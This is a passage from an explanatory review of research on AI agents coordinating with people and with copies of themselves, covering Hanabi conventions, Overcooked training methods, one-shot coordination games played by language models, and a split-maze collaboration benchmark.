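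Off-belief agents at level 1 chose cards with a literal failure probability of 7.8 per cent, and about 6 per cent of their plays failed, a gap of +1.57 points. Hu and colleagues also released level 5 agents, which they did not include in their paper. These agents chose riskier cards, with a literal failure probability of 24.1 per cent, but only about 2 per cent of their plays failed, a gap of +21.68 points. The gap for pairs of people was +26.16 points.

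A larger gap doesn't mean greater skill. Level 5 agents averaged 24.16 points and the human players 18.52. The human players came from a website whose community publishes and teaches a system of conventions, so casual players may have a smaller gap.

*What and Where in Identifying and Quantifying Conventions* traces about three quarters of level 5's gap to a single habit of playing a card straight after the partner hints its colour. A colour hint had in effect come to mean "play this card", since these plays failed 0.8 per cent of the time, compared with the 41.1 per cent expected from the hints' literal meaning.

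The researchers then blocked the agents from making such plays and had them take their next-best action instead. Blocking every play that immediately followed a colour hint on the card lowered the score from 24.10 to 22.07. This left most of the convention intact, because the agents often played the hinted card a turn later. Blocking the agents from ever playing a card known only by colour lowered the score by 5.77 points.

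The researchers also sorted plays into narrower situations and blocked the eight that contributed most to the gap. Blocking each one separately lowered the score by a combined 0.77 points, but blocking all eight at once lowered it by 1.84. When one signal is unavailable, agents can convey much the same thing through another, so they lose more when the alternatives are blocked too. The researchers did not retrain the agents after blocking, and retrained agents would probably lose less.

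### What people do that the agents don't

In most common situations, people relied on inference no more than level 2 agents did. The main difference is in hints that point to a different card from the one they name. Players on the website teach a move called a finesse, in which a hint about one card signals that the partner should play another from an agreed position. When people played an unhinted card right after a colour hint about a different card, the literal failure probability was 69.6 per cent, but only 5.7 per cent of these plays failed. Level 5 agents almost never make this play.

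*What and Where in Identifying and Quantifying Conventions* offers a possible reason. Every level interprets a hint through the policy below it, and the bottom policy never uses a hint about one card to refer to another. If so, adding levels would not produce the finesse. People learned the finesse by being taught it, and off-belief learning leaves out this way of reaching a shared convention.

This matters for tests that replace people with artificial stand-ins, such as the Ad-Hoc Human-AI Coordination Challenge (AH2AC2). Its stand-ins are based on human games from the same website, and its designers released 1,858 two-player games. *What and Where in Identifying and Quantifying Conventions* reports a convention gap of +27.62 points in those games and the same frequent use of indirect hints. Clones trained on human play kept the conventions that people share with agents but lost the ones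 that only people use. An agent could therefore do well with a clone but misunderstand a person's finesse.

People also do better when their partner chooses hints to prompt a particular action. Fukushima and colleagues examined 2,035 games in which people played with one of three hand-written programs. The literal risk of the cards people played was similar with all three, between 38 and 41 per cent. But their plays failed 34.4 per cent of the time with the program that picks hints for their information, and as little as 14.4 per cent of the time with programs that pick hints to prompt an action.

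### Overcooked and the stubborn chef

Carroll, Shah and colleagues (2019), in *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination*, built a simplified version of the video game Overcooked to study cooperation between AI agents and people. Two cooks move around a small grid, where they put three onions in a pot, wait for the soup to cook, and serve it in a dish. Both earn 20 points per soup. Neither player has hidden information. The hard part is dividing the work and keeping out of each other's way, and the researchers designed five kitchens that make this difficult in different ways.

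The researchers collected about 16 games between people for each kitchen, split them in half, and trained a model to imitate human play on each half. One model served as a training partner and the other as a stand-in for people in the tests. Agents trained by self-play did very well with themselves and far worse with the stand-in. Agents trained with the first model did much better with the stand-in, although both models were crude and sometimes got stuck walking into things.

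The researchers also recruited 60 people, each of whom played all five kitchens with one type of agent. The agents trained with the imitator scored significantly higher than self-play agents (p = 0.01). They were clearly ahead in three kitchens and roughly level with the best alternative in the other two. Carroll and colleagues think their advantage was smaller than in simulation because real people learn to work around an agent's habits, which the stand-in cannot do.

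These habits are much like those of the swerving robots described earlier. In a ring-shaped kitchen, self-play agents usually expected everyone on a given stretch to move in the same direction, either clockwise or anticlockwise. People had no such preference, so agents kept bumping into them until they gave way. In a kitchen with two pots, the agents used only the top one, and would stand waiting for its soup while their human partner filled the bottom one.

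### Training with a varied population

*Collaborating with Humans without Human Data* (Strouse, McKee and colleagues, 2021) introduces Fictitious Co-Play, which trains an agent to cooperate with people without the expense of recording them. The researchers first train 32 agents in self-play, varying only the random seed, so the agents develop different habits. They keep three versions of each agent, from the start of training, from the point where it earned half its final reward, and from the end. A new agent then learns to cooperate with all 96 versions.

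The 96 partners no longer learn, so the new agent has to adjust to them. When agents in a population learn together, they instead tend to converge on the same way of playing, so the population offers little more variety than self-play.

Strouse and colleagues tested the agents in five kitchens with partners not seen in training: an agent that imitated human play, self-play agents that varied in seed, architecture and amount of training, and untrained agents that acted roughly at random. The table gives the average number of soups delivered per game, including results from when the researchers changed the training population.

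| Test partner | Full method | Without earlier versions | Varied architectures added | Varied architectures, without earlier versions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitator of people | 10.6 | 4.7 | 9.9 | 7.0 |
| Varied self-play agents | 11.2 | 6.9 | 11.1 | 8.6 |
| Untrained agents | 8.6 | 1.0 | 8.4 | 3.2 |

Removing the earlier versions cut deliveries by more than half with the imitator, even though the agent still trained with 32 partners. Part of the benefit must therefore come from practice with clumsy partners, who leave the kitchen in states that a competent pair would never reach. Carroll and colleagues had considered a similar explanation for their own result, that training with an imitator helps mainly by exposing the agent to more situations, but thought it unlikely. Strouse and colleagues' experiments make it more plausible, because agents that had never trained with an imitator of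 people did better with one than agents that had.

The advantage persisted when 114 people each played 20 one-minute games with different agents. Teams of a person and a Fictitious Co-Play agent delivered more soups on average than any other teams (p < 0.001), and people preferred these agents to all the others. Fictitious Co-Play agents also used the two pots about equally, as people do, while all the other agents strongly favoured one.

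### Training in many kitchens

Carroll and colleagues also suggested training one agent on arbitrary kitchens, reasoning that it could not memorise a route and might have to learn the general habits that people use. *Automatic Curriculum Design for Zero-Shot Human-AI Coordination* (2025) took a similar approach, generating 6,000 kitchens for training and testing the agents with a stand-in for people in five unseen ones. Jha and colleagues also trained self-play agents across many generated kitchens in 2025, and found that the variety alone led to effective cooperation with people.

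Training in varied environments does not always prepare agents to cooperate with strangers. *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination* (Zhang, Liang and colleagues, 2026) describes a foraging game in which two agents on a grid earn a reward only if they both go to the same one of two goals. Agents trained by self-play with the goals in many positions handled new positions well, but their scores dropped when they met agents from other training runs. The two goals are equally good wherever they are placed, so each run can still settle on its own way of choosing between them. In a kitchen game, the layout more often makes one plan better than another.

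Zhang and colleagues vary both the environments and the partners during training. They train a few self-play agents across many environments, keep early, middle and late versions of each, and then train a new agent with these as partners, again across many environments. The new agent also learns to predict what the game will look like a moment later, which requires some idea of what its partner is about to do. In the foraging game with new goal positions and new partners, it scored about twice as much as agents trained only by self-play in varied environments.

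In Overcooked, the older methods trained separately on each of the five standard kitchens, while the new agents trained on none of them. The new agents still had the best average cross-play score. In 100 newly generated kitchens, the methods that train on a single kitchen failed altogether. In games with 73 people in two of the standard kitchens, the new agents outscored all five alternatives, including Fictitious Co-Play, and people rated them more adaptable.

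These agents also adapt during a game. In one situation the researchers studied, an agent working with a well-trained partner put its onion in the nearest pot, expecting the partner to add another. With a poorly trained partner, it used the other pot, where its onion was enough to start a soup cooking. Hu and colleagues note that people also adjust to each other within a game, and that their method, off-belief learning, doesn't capture this.

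### What compatibility costs

Agents that avoid private codes sometimes have to give up points. Strangers lose 0.1 points in the lever game and 5 of 10 possible points in the game with the cat and the dog. Better training could not remove the loss in these games, because the best plan requires an arbitrary choice that strangers have no way to agree on.

In Hanabi, level 1 of off-belief learning scores about 3 points lower in self-play than Other-Play, 20.92 against 24.14, but by level 4 the difference is 0.04. Hu and colleagues prove that each level scores at least as well as the one below, apart from a term that shrinks to zero as the agents become more decisive. Separate runs arrive at nearly the same policy, so cross-play improves along with self-play. Higher levels can recover the lost points because Hanabi's best conventions aren't entirely arbitrary. If your partner gives useful hints,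 it makes sense to treat a hinted card as playable, and every run can learn this. The entropy bonus described in the previous section also closes the gap between self-play and cross-play in two-player Hanabi, and it lowers the self-play score by only 0.03 points.

In Overcooked, the main drawback is the computing required. Strouse and colleagues trained 32 agents to produce one, and Zhang and colleagues spent about a day on each of the two stages of training. It is harder to tell how much self-play performance the final agents lose. Agents score lower with people than two self-play agents score together, partly because people are slower. Even an agent trained with the stand-in for a human player that Carroll and colleagues used for testing scored lower with it than self-play agents scored with each other.

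### Compatible with whom?

Cross-play normally pairs agents made by the same method, so a high score might only result from that shared method. Scores with unfamiliar partners give this objection some support. Other-Play agents average 21.77 with one another, but only 4.05 with Colour Bot and 8.55 with Clone Bot. Off-belief agents at level 4 do much better, but they still fall from 23.76 with one another to 14.46 with Rank Bot.

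As the off-belief level increases, scores with Colour Bot rise from 13.21 to 21.78, while scores with Rank Bot peak at level 2 and then decline, as we would expect if the agents are settling on colour hints to mark playable cards. The agents agree with each other because they all derive the same convention, but this doesn't help them with a partner who derived a different one. Cui and colleagues trained a hierarchy with a best response, which scored more evenly, at about 17 points with each bot. Its final agent had practised with partners at several levels of skill.

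Clone Bot's results are harder to interpret because it is a weak player. In the three-player game, it scores only 17.46 with copies of itself, so off-belief agents lose some points with it that no partner could win.

Designers who share a training algorithm still share much less than they would in a joint training run. The Yokai experiments of Wolski and colleagues suggest that designers don't need to copy one another's programs, but they do need to agree on the algorithm. It is an open question whether the result extends from Other-Play to off-belief learning.

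People are the best test, since they follow no training recipe. Fictitious Co-Play and the method from Zhang and colleagues both worked well with people, which is good evidence that varied training helps agents cooperate with new kinds of partners. But every agent in those training populations was trying to earn the game's reward. *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* (2023) describes a kitchen where tomato soup takes many more moves than onion soup. All the self-play agents in the training population cooked onion soup. When a person who preferred tomatoes began a tomato soup, the Fictitious Co-Play agent spoiled it.

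## Copies of a language model that must choose without talking

The agents that learned Hanabi and Overcooked became good at cooperating by playing the same kind of game many times. Two copies of a language model may have to play a game that neither has practised, without talking. Each can predict its partner's choice by working out its own. This helps when the two need to do the same thing, but not when they need to do different things, as the people in the corridor do. Researchers study both cases with one-shot games, in which all the players choose once, at the same time.

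### Two robots and two charging bays

*Opinion-Guided Layered Strategies for Decentralized Coordination* (2026) gives a simple example of anti-coordination. Two robots stand between two charging bays, and each bay can serve only one of them. Each robot picks a bay without knowing the other's choice. Suppose both earn 1 point if they pick different bays and nothing if they collide:

| | Robot 2 goes left | Robot 2 goes right |
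|---|---|---|
| Robot 1 goes left | 0, 0 | 1, 1 |
| Robot 1 goes right | 1, 1 | 0, 0 |

The robots are in a Nash equilibrium whenever they take different bays, since neither gains by switching alone. They are also in equilibrium if each picks a bay by tossing a fair coin. The other robot is then equally likely to be in either bay, so each earns 0.5 on average whichever bay it picks, and neither gains by choosing another way.

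If the robots run the same deterministic program on the same input, they pick the same bay and earn nothing every time. Randomness lets them split up some of the time, although *Opinion-Guided Layered Strategies* concludes that identical robots never can, whatever their strategy. If each robot independently goes left with probability $p$, they split up with probability $2p(1-p)$, which is highest, at 50 per cent, when $p = 1/2$. Tossing fair coins is therefore the best they can do if nothing tells them apart.

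When players must choose differently, picking at random works better the more options there are. Ballestero, Hosseini and colleagues (2026), in *Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture*, prove that a player who picks evenly among $n$ options differs from its partner with probability $(n-1)/n$, whatever the partner does, which is 90 per cent with ten bays. When the players have to match, as in the lever game, copies do better to avoid randomness and rely on making the same choice.

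### Thirteen models that play themselves

In *Do LLMs Beat Nash?*, Sinishaw, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tested 13 language models in about 53,000 one-shot games. They told each instance that its counterpart was running the same model, showed it the payoffs and asked it to maximise its own reward. They also rotated the action labels so that a habit of choosing the first option would not be mistaken for coordination. Two of the models, Gemini 3.5 Flash and GPT-5.6 Luna, are commercial, and the other eleven are small open-weight models.

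The researchers scored each game by comparing the players' combined payoff $a$ with three reference points. $N$ is the combined payoff in the worst symmetric equilibrium, where both players use the same strategy. $O$ and $W$ are the best and worst combined payoffs the game allows.

$$s = \begin{cases} \dfrac{a-N}{O-N} & \text{if } a \ge N \\[2ex] \dfrac{a-N}{N-W} & \text{if } a < N \end{cases}$$

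In the charging-bay game, only the coin toss is symmetric, so $N = 1$, while $O = 2$ and $W = 0$. Copies that always collide score −1, copies that toss coins score 0, and copies that always split up score 1. A score of −0.5 means they collide three times out of four. If the game rewarded matching instead, copies that always made the same choice would score 1 without reasoning about their partner.

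Most models did well when they had to make the same choice. In the stag hunt, two players can cooperate for a large prize or each take a smaller, safe one. The open-weight models Gemma 3 12B and Mistral 7B scored between 0.7 and 0.9 in this game and in one where both players benefit from each other's contributions. In anti-coordination, however, Gemma 3 12B, Gemma 2 9B and Gemma 3 4B all scored below −0.5.

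These models could have scored about 0 by giving the actions equal probabilities. Each instance returned a probability for every action, and the researchers calculated the expected payoff from the two answers, so the low scores can't be due to difficulty in behaving randomly. The models favoured one action, and their copies favoured the same one.

The two commercial models avoided this problem. GPT-5.6 Luna scored between 0.86 and 1.00 in four of the seven types of game, including anti-coordination. Copies that choose in exactly the same way cannot average much above 0 in anti-coordination, so the copies must have had some way to tell themselves apart. The most likely clue is that the researchers addressed one instance as Player 1 and the other as Player 2, which allows a rule such as "Player 1 takes the first option". Sinishaw and colleagues attribute the open-weight models' failures to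 the lack of any such clue, but the commercial models' scores suggest that the smaller models had the clue and didn't use it.

Reasoning alike can also stop players from matching when they prefer different options. Suppose they earn points only if they choose the same option, with 3 for the player who prefers it and 2 for the other. If each tosses a suitably weighted coin, each earns 1.2 on average, which is less than either would earn if they settled on one option. If both copies reason "I should go for my favourite", they choose different options and earn nothing. Gemma 4 e4B scored −0.88 in games of this type.

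Among the open-weight models, which have between 1 and 14 billion weights, the larger ones did not consistently score higher. The commercial models scored higher than the open-weight models, but they ran on different systems and played a different number of games, so the researchers don't claim that greater capability explains the difference.

### Teams of four to six copies

Coordination was less reliable in larger groups. Sinishaw and colleagues also split four to six copies of a model into two teams, with payoffs that depended on how many members of each team chose each action. They tested only the small models in these games, leaving out the two commercial ones because of the cost.

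With two actions to choose from, eight of the eleven models scored below 0 in the matching game, which rewards the two teams for dividing their choices in similar proportions. The best two, DeepSeek-R1 14B and Gemma 4 e4B, scored only 0.13. All eleven scored above 0 in a game that rewards the teams only when enough members of each choose a certain action. With three actions, most models scored below 0 in nearly every game, and Gemma 4 e4B's score in the matching game dropped from 0.13 to −0.12.

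The researchers suggest that having more actions makes it harder to guess how team-mates will divide up. Three team-mates can split between two actions in 4 ways and among three actions in 10. With a single partner, scores stayed about the same from two actions to ten. But the team games had different rules from the two-player ones, and some of them set teams against each other, so it is hard to tell how much of the decline comes from the size of the group.

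### Sharing a model and knowing about it

Every game in this benchmark paired copies that knew they were copies, so the results can't show whether two different models would have been worse at making the same choice or better at making different ones. They also can't separate the effect of having the same weights from the effect of knowing it.

Ballestero and colleagues separated these effects. In November 2025, they asked 16 models to answer 12 open-ended questions, such as "name any city in the world", and collected 50 answers per question from each model under each of three sets of instructions. One group of instances only had to name something. A second group earned a reward only if another language model gave the same answer, and a third only if it gave a different one. The researchers gave the same tasks to 301 people, who worked with human partners. The table gives the percentage of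 pairs whose answers matched.

| Pair | Just naming something | Trying to match | Trying to differ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copies of one model | 58 | 72 | 27 |
| Two different models | 37 | 53 | 9 |
| Two people | 14 | 31 | 4 |

Two copies of the same model agreed more often than two different models did, by 19 percentage points when agreement was the goal and by 18 when it was a mistake. Every model was told the same thing about its partner, that it was "another LLM", so this difference comes from the models themselves. Different models also agreed more often than people did, as we might expect, since they learned from much of the same text.

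The researchers then told the models that they were facing an identical copy and changed nothing else. On average, agreement between copies rose by 1.7 points when they were trying to match and fell by 2.0 points when they were trying to differ. Neither change was statistically significant. However, models that don't write out their reasoning before answering became significantly better at differing.

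The experiment by Ballestero and colleagues suggests that, at least for open-ended questions, having the same weights makes anti-coordination harder, while knowing about the shared identity makes little difference or helps slightly. Sinishaw and colleagues, by contrast, describe that knowledge as a liability in anti-coordination.

Results also varied widely between models. When trying to differ, copies of Gemma 3 27B still agreed 93 per cent of the time, while copies of DeepSeek-R1 agreed 11 per cent of the time. Copies of Claude 4 Sonnet agreed on 89 per cent of answers when they were simply naming something, but on 79 per cent when they were trying to match, so thinking about the partner can disrupt agreement that habit would have produced.

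### What the models agree on

In the lever game, strangers could single out a lever only by its payment. Words have associations, which give language models many more ways to single out an option. A focal point is an option that people or agents who can't communicate tend to choose because it stands out. For example, two people who must meet in Paris but can't communicate might both go to the Eiffel Tower. The economist Thomas Schelling introduced the idea.

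The answers that Ballestero and colleagues collected show that models use focal points to coordinate. When models had only to name a positive number, 7 was the most common answer and 5.8 per cent of answers were 1. When they had to match, 78.8 per cent were 1. Models also relied on associations when they had to differ, which often led them to the same answer. Asked for a letter that another model wouldn't choose, they picked Q almost a third of the time, because each copy was looking for an obscure letter.

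Aharon, La Malfa and colleagues (2026), in *Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models*, compared models with people on multiple-choice questions from an experiment in Amsterdam and Nottingham. They measured agreement with the coordination index, which is the probability that two players drawn at random from a group made the same choice. If $m_j$ of the $n$ players choose option $j$, the index is

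$$CI = \sum_j \frac{m_j(m_j-1)}{n(n-1)}$$

Suppose ten players choose among five cities, and six pick Paris, three pick Rome and one picks Oslo. Then

$$CI = \frac{6 \times 5 + 3 \times 2 + 1 \times 0}{10 \times 9} = 0.4$$

Multiplying by the number of options gives the normalised index, here 2.0. Players who choose at random score about 1, and the maximum with five options is 5.

About 50 people in each city had answered 14 questions. Some picked whatever they liked, some guessed what a partner had picked, and some tried to coordinate with a partner. Aharon and colleagues gave the same questions to language models, with 90 runs per question and the options in three orders. The table shows the normalised index for people, three Llama models pooled, and two Qwen models pooled.

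| Task | People | Llama models | Qwen models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amsterdam, pick | 1.12 | 2.02 | 1.77 |
| Amsterdam, guess | 1.27 | 1.79 | 1.82 |
| Amsterdam, coordinate | 1.85 | 2.24 | 1.92 |
| Nottingham, pick | 1.20 | 2.21 | 1.99 |
| Nottingham, guess | 1.98 | 2.01 | 2.11 |
| Nottingham, coordinate | 2.18 | 2.50 | 2.14 |

People agreed much more when they tried to coordinate than when they just picked, with gains of 0.73 in Amsterdam and 0.98 in Nottingham. The models gained at most 0.29, and most of their agreement was already present when they were just picking.

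When the researchers pooled seven models from three families, the models did about as well as people in Amsterdam but clearly worse than people in Nottingham. Pooling only models from one family improved agreement on every task. The paper's appendix states that people in Nottingham still beat each family at guessing and coordinating, which doesn't fit the figures for the Llama models in the table above. Each family consists of different versions and sizes of a model, so the comparison shows the gain from pooling related models, not copies. Two copies that saw the same list might also do better than these figures suggest, since models often choose the first option, which leads them to different choices when the order differs.

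Models and people also chose differently on some of the Nottingham questions. Offered a choice of winning champagne, chocolate, money, a trophy or nothing, people trying to coordinate mostly chose money and reached an index of 4.33, while the models most often chose chocolate and reached 2.71. Among 1978, 1979, 1980, 1981 and 2000, people favoured the round number, while many models chose 1979 because it is the only prime. Models can therefore agree with one another on an answer that would fail with a person. When the researchers mixed people's answers with those of GPT-oss-120B, the index for coordinating was lower than for people alone, by 0.54 in Amsterdam and 0.87 in Nottingham.

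When Aharon and colleagues raised the reasoning effort of two GPT-oss models from low to medium to high, agreement stayed about the same or got worse. The larger model's reasoning often grew more elaborate and then ended in an arbitrary rule, such as choosing the first option in a list that the researchers had shuffled. Telling the models that they and their partner were from Nottingham helped much more, since it pointed them to the associations that people there had used.

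*Can LLMs Coordinate?*, a small experiment posted on a forum, tested five models from different companies on 75 short prompts, asking each to match the others. All five answered "7" for a number between 1 and 10 and "pond" for a minor lake, and four answered "Springfield" for a minor American town. But when asked for an AI model, Grok 4 answered "Grok". On average, each model matched between 1.64 and 1.84 of the other four per prompt, so a typical pair agreed about 43 per cent of the time.

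One commenter objected that the models might be repeating common patterns without thinking about each other. The poster quoted a model's reasoning about what the others would choose, but agreed that the experiment needed a baseline of answers from models with no reason to match. Ballestero and colleagues, who measured such a baseline, found that different models agreed on 37 per cent of answers without trying to match and 53 per cent when trying, so common patterns explain some of the agreement and trying to match adds to it.

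### Telling copies apart

Copies that need to give different answers can choose more randomly or use something that distinguishes them. Ballestero and colleagues asked each model to list up to 100 valid answers and then choose one at random. When both copies did this, they gave the same answer 12 per cent of the time, down from 27 per cent when they simply tried to differ. Copies choosing evenly among the valid answers would have matched only about 2 per cent of the time, so the models were still far from random. When the copies had different instructions, with one following this procedure and the other simply trying to differ, they matched 4 per cent of the time, about as rarely as two people.

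Another way to add randomness is to raise the temperature, a setting that controls how much chance goes into a model's choice of words. The lowest temperatures significantly increased agreement between copies on every task, which helped when they needed to match and hurt when they needed to differ. The highest temperatures appeared to reduce agreement, but the effect was not statistically significant. People were still better at differing than the models were at any temperature.

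Setting one temperature for a whole team forces this trade-off between matching and differing, and many jobs require both. *Theory of Scene* tests a way around it in a multi-step game. Two copies must collect eight targets within ten steps, choosing at the same time and without messages. Some targets count only if exactly one agent selects them, and others only if both do. At temperature zero, the copies never finished when the targets had to be divided. Naming one "Leader" and the other "Follower" didn't help, because neither name specifies who should take which target.

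Randomness alone can't fix this. Agents that draw from the same probabilities over $K$ targets choose different ones with probability at most $1 - 1/K$, which is 7/8 with eight targets. If they never collide, they need four steps, with eight, six, four and then two targets left. The chance of getting through all four without a collision is at most

$$\tfrac{7}{8} \times \tfrac{5}{6} \times \tfrac{3}{4} \times \tfrac{1}{2} \approx 0.27$$

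The paper proposes a prompt that asks each agent to judge from the scene whether a target needs one agent or both, divide the work for the whole team, and do the part assigned to its role. Since the copies reason alike, they tend to arrive at the same division and, having different roles, go to different targets. At a temperature of 0.7, copies with an ordinary reasoning prompt succeeded in 40.7 per cent of games where they had to divide the targets and 96.7 per cent where they had to go to the same one. With the new prompt, they succeeded in 99.3 and 100 per cent. They also did best on the opening step, before either had seen the other act, which is closest to a one-shot choice. The researchers designed both the prompt and the game, so the margin may be smaller elsewhere, but the prompt also beat the alternatives in Overcooked.

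## Pairs of models that each see half of a maze

Agents that can talk can agree on conventions as they go instead of guessing each other's choices, so it may matter less whether they run the same model. Davidson, Fourney and colleagues (2026) tested this in *The Collaboration Gap* by showing two language models different halves of a maze and having them solve it together. They paired each of 32 models with a copy of itself, and some with other models.

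### The maze and the score

The maze is a six-by-six grid. About 30 per cent of the cells are walls, and the route from start to goal averages seven to nine moves. Each agent gets a copy of the map, written out in symbols, with about half the cells hidden. Together, the two copies show every cell. The agents take turns sending messages in any form they like, for up to 50 turns. They move one cell at a time, a move counts only when both agree to it, and stepping into a wall ends the game. The prompts describe the partner as "another agent", without naming its model.

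The researchers also had each model work alone, to separate poor teamwork from poor maze-solving. In one solo condition the model saw the complete map, and in the other it saw both half-maps and had to combine them. They ran each solo condition 100 times per model, each same-model pair 100 times, and each mixed pair at least 50 times.

The score gives partial credit. Let $a$ be the length of the shortest route from start to goal, and $b$ the distance that remains from the last valid position the agents reached. Then

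$$\text{score} = \frac{a-b}{a}$$

If the shortest route takes eight moves and the pair stops two moves short of the goal, it scores 0.75. A pair that never leaves the start scores 0, and a pair that ends up two steps down a dead end scores −0.25. Pairs can score moderately well without solving many mazes. Two copies of GPT-4.1 mini average 0.39 but reach the goal in only 1 per cent of mazes.

Because agents describe their moves in many ways, a language model (GPT-4.1) reads each conversation and lists the moves both sides agreed on. A program then interprets the list under many notations, such as directions or coordinates counted from different corners, and keeps the most favourable reading. Two other models, o3 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, mostly gave the same grades. The grading mistakes that the researchers found by hand lowered scores. For example, the program marked two copies of GPT-5 as failing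 because it couldn't read their notation "r1c2", for row 1, column 2.

### Worse with a copy than alone

Half of the models solved nearly every maze alone when they saw the full map. About a third did clearly worse when they had to combine two half-maps. Nearly all of them did worse again when working with a copy of themselves. Davidson and colleagues call this last drop the collaboration gap.

The gap varies widely between models. Two copies of GPT-5 scored 0.99, and two copies of o3 scored 0.88. GPT-4.1 scored 0.55 with its copy, and GPT-5 nano scored 0.38. The gap was especially large for distilled models, which are small models trained to imitate a larger one. Size alone doesn't explain this, since Grok 3 mini, which its developer reportedly built at its size instead of distilling, scored 0.90 with its copy, while the larger Grok 3 scored only 0.41.

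Long conversations are unlikely to explain the gap between solo agents and pairs, because most ended within 20 to 40 short messages. A solo agent plans the whole route in one answer and gets a chance to check it, while a pair commits to its route one move at a time and has to keep track of where it is. Some of the gap may therefore come from working step by step rather than from dealing with a partner. The instructions also told agents that the game was timed and to hurry, which may have discouraged pairs from comparing maps before they set off.

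### When copies read a message differently

One conversation between two copies of Grok 3 went wrong because the agents wrote coordinates in different orders. The agent that spoke first put the row before the column, without saying so, and proposed moving right from (1,1) to (1,2), which was open. Its partner's map showed a wall below the start, in row 2, column 1, but the partner put the column first and so reported a wall at (1,2). The start and the goal, (1,1) and (5,5), are the same in either order, so they did not reveal the mismatch. The first agent accepted that the open cell was a wall, and the two agreed that it was safe to move down, into the real wall. The first agent had added to the confusion by listing the cell below the start as open, though its own map hid that cell.

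Grok 3 can write coordinates in either order, and which one an instance uses depends on its prompt and on chance. Two copies with the same weights may therefore read a message differently. Unlike players in the lever game, these agents could have fixed the problem with one sentence.

In research on conversation, grounding means making sure that both sides understand a message the same way. o3 opens by writing out its map with numbered rows and columns, stating that coordinates give the row first and count from the top left, and asking about the hidden cells next to the start. GPT-4.1 mini opens with a greeting, explains some of the symbols, and asks what its partner sees near the start.

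Davidson and colleagues measured grounding in about 50 conversations from each of 53 pairings. Language models recorded whether each agent had established the start and goal, shared its map and merged the two maps, and whether the merging happened early. Pairings that did more grounding scored higher, with a correlation of 0.69. Pairs that planned more than three moves ahead scored 0.75 on average, and pairs that went step by step scored 0.47. Planning ahead was linked to higher scores only when the pair had also done some grounding, as we would expect, since an agent can only guess at a route through cells it can't see. Stronger models do more grounding and also solve mazes better, so the correlation may overstate how much grounding helps. The researchers tried to allow for this, but only by sorting models into weak, medium and strong.

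### Pairs of different models

The table shows some of the scores for mixed pairs, with 95 per cent confidence intervals.

| Model A | Model B | A with its copy | B with its copy | Mixed, A opens | Mixed, B opens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | GPT-4.1 mini | 0.88 ± 0.03 | 0.39 ± 0.02 | 0.77 ± 0.04 | 0.62 ± 0.06 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | GPT-4.1 mini | 0.36 ± 0.03 | 0.39 ± 0.02 | 0.32 ± 0.09 | 0.28 ± 0.07 |
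| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.76 ± 0.06 | 0.48 ± 0.06 | 0.86 ± 0.06 | 0.68 ± 0.07 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 0.76 ± 0.06 | 0.36 ± 0.03 | 0.71 ± 0.07 | 0.61 ± 0.08 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | GPT-4.1 mini | 0.76 ± 0.06 | 0.39 ± 0.02 | 0.58 ± 0.10 | 0.47 ± 0.10 |

A mixed pair usually scores no higher than the stronger model paired with a copy of itself. This is a little surprising, because the stronger agent can refuse any bad move. The score also depends on which agent speaks first. o3 and GPT-4.1 mini score 0.77 when o3 opens and 0.62 when GPT-4.1 mini does. The agent that replies tends to imitate the one that opened. In one conversation, GPT-4.1 mini began by just proposing a move, and o3 agreed and suggested the next step instead of writing out its map.

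Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and GPT-4.1 mini scored lower together than either did with a copy of itself. The difference was small, though, and when Flash-Lite went first, the interval for the mixed pair's score included both same-model scores.

Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4 did better together than either did with a copy of itself, but only when Gemini went first. This evidence is also weak, because the interval for the mixed pair overlaps with the one for two copies of Gemini, and this is the best case among dozens of combinations. In addition, two copies of Claude Sonnet 4 sometimes split up to explore the maze separately. The rules don't clearly forbid this, but the grading program counted it as a failure. With fairer grading, the two copies might have come closer to the mixed pair.

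With two copies of each of two models, you can pair each model with its copy or form two mixed pairs, with a different model going first in each. Davidson and colleagues published enough scores to compare these options for 33 combinations of models. The mixed pairs score only 0.01 higher on average, and the difference is zero without Claude Sonnet 4. So these results give no sign that copies are generally better partners.

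However, models from the same company may work better together. Excluding Claude Sonnet 4, mixing models raises the score by about 0.02 on average when both come from the same company and lowers it by about 0.05 when they don't. Gemini 2.5 Flash also did better with Flash-Lite than with GPT-4.1 mini, although those two weaker models score about the same when paired with copies of themselves. These differences are small, and the researchers chose the combinations to test other things.

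### How often pairs disagree

Davidson and colleagues also examined disagreements, which occurred in about half of the conversations they annotated. Some were about facts, such as whether a cell was a wall, and others were about strategy or what a message meant.

After adjusting for the strength and developer of each model, the odds of any disagreement between copies were 0.60 times the odds in mixed pairs. The odds of an event with probability $p$ are $p/(1-p)$, so if a mixed pair disagreed in 50 per cent of conversations, its odds would be 1. Copies would then have odds of 0.6 and disagree in $0.6/1.6$, or 37.5 per cent, of conversations. The ratio for different models from the same developer was 0.83, which was too close to 1, or no difference, to rule out chance.

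The researchers conclude that running the same model reduces how often agents disagree but has little effect on what they disagree about. In conversations that contained a disagreement, copies were about as likely as mixed pairs to argue over strategy or meaning (odds ratio 0.97). They were less likely to argue over facts (odds ratio 0.66), which fits the conclusion less well.

Fewer disagreements are not always better, because a disagreement can expose a mistake. In one conversation, Gemini 2.5 Flash misread its own map and wrongly reported a wall. Grok 3 mini pointed out that the map Gemini had shared showed an open cell, Gemini checked again, and the pair carried on. In another, two copies of Gemini 2.5 Pro agreed to move down although both their maps showed a wall there, and one of them mentioned the wall only afterwards.

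### One opening message

Because the opening message has so much influence, Davidson and colleagues tested whether a strong model could help a weak pair by starting the conversation, a method they call relay inference. o3 talked with a weaker model for the first two, four, six or eight turns. A second copy of the weaker model then replaced o3, and the two copies finished the maze.

Pairs of GPT-4.1 mini and pairs of Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite scored substantially higher after a single message from o3 than when left to organise themselves. o3 had seen only its own half of the map when it wrote the message, so it couldn't have given away the route. The researchers think the message helped by fixing the notation and the starting point, which left the weaker models to follow instructions. The message also included an accurate copy of half the map, which may account for part of the gain.

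The researchers also tried the reverse, starting with two copies of a weak model and replacing one with o3 partway through. The later they made the switch, the less it helped, probably because o3 picked up the weak models' habits.

### What the maze leaves out

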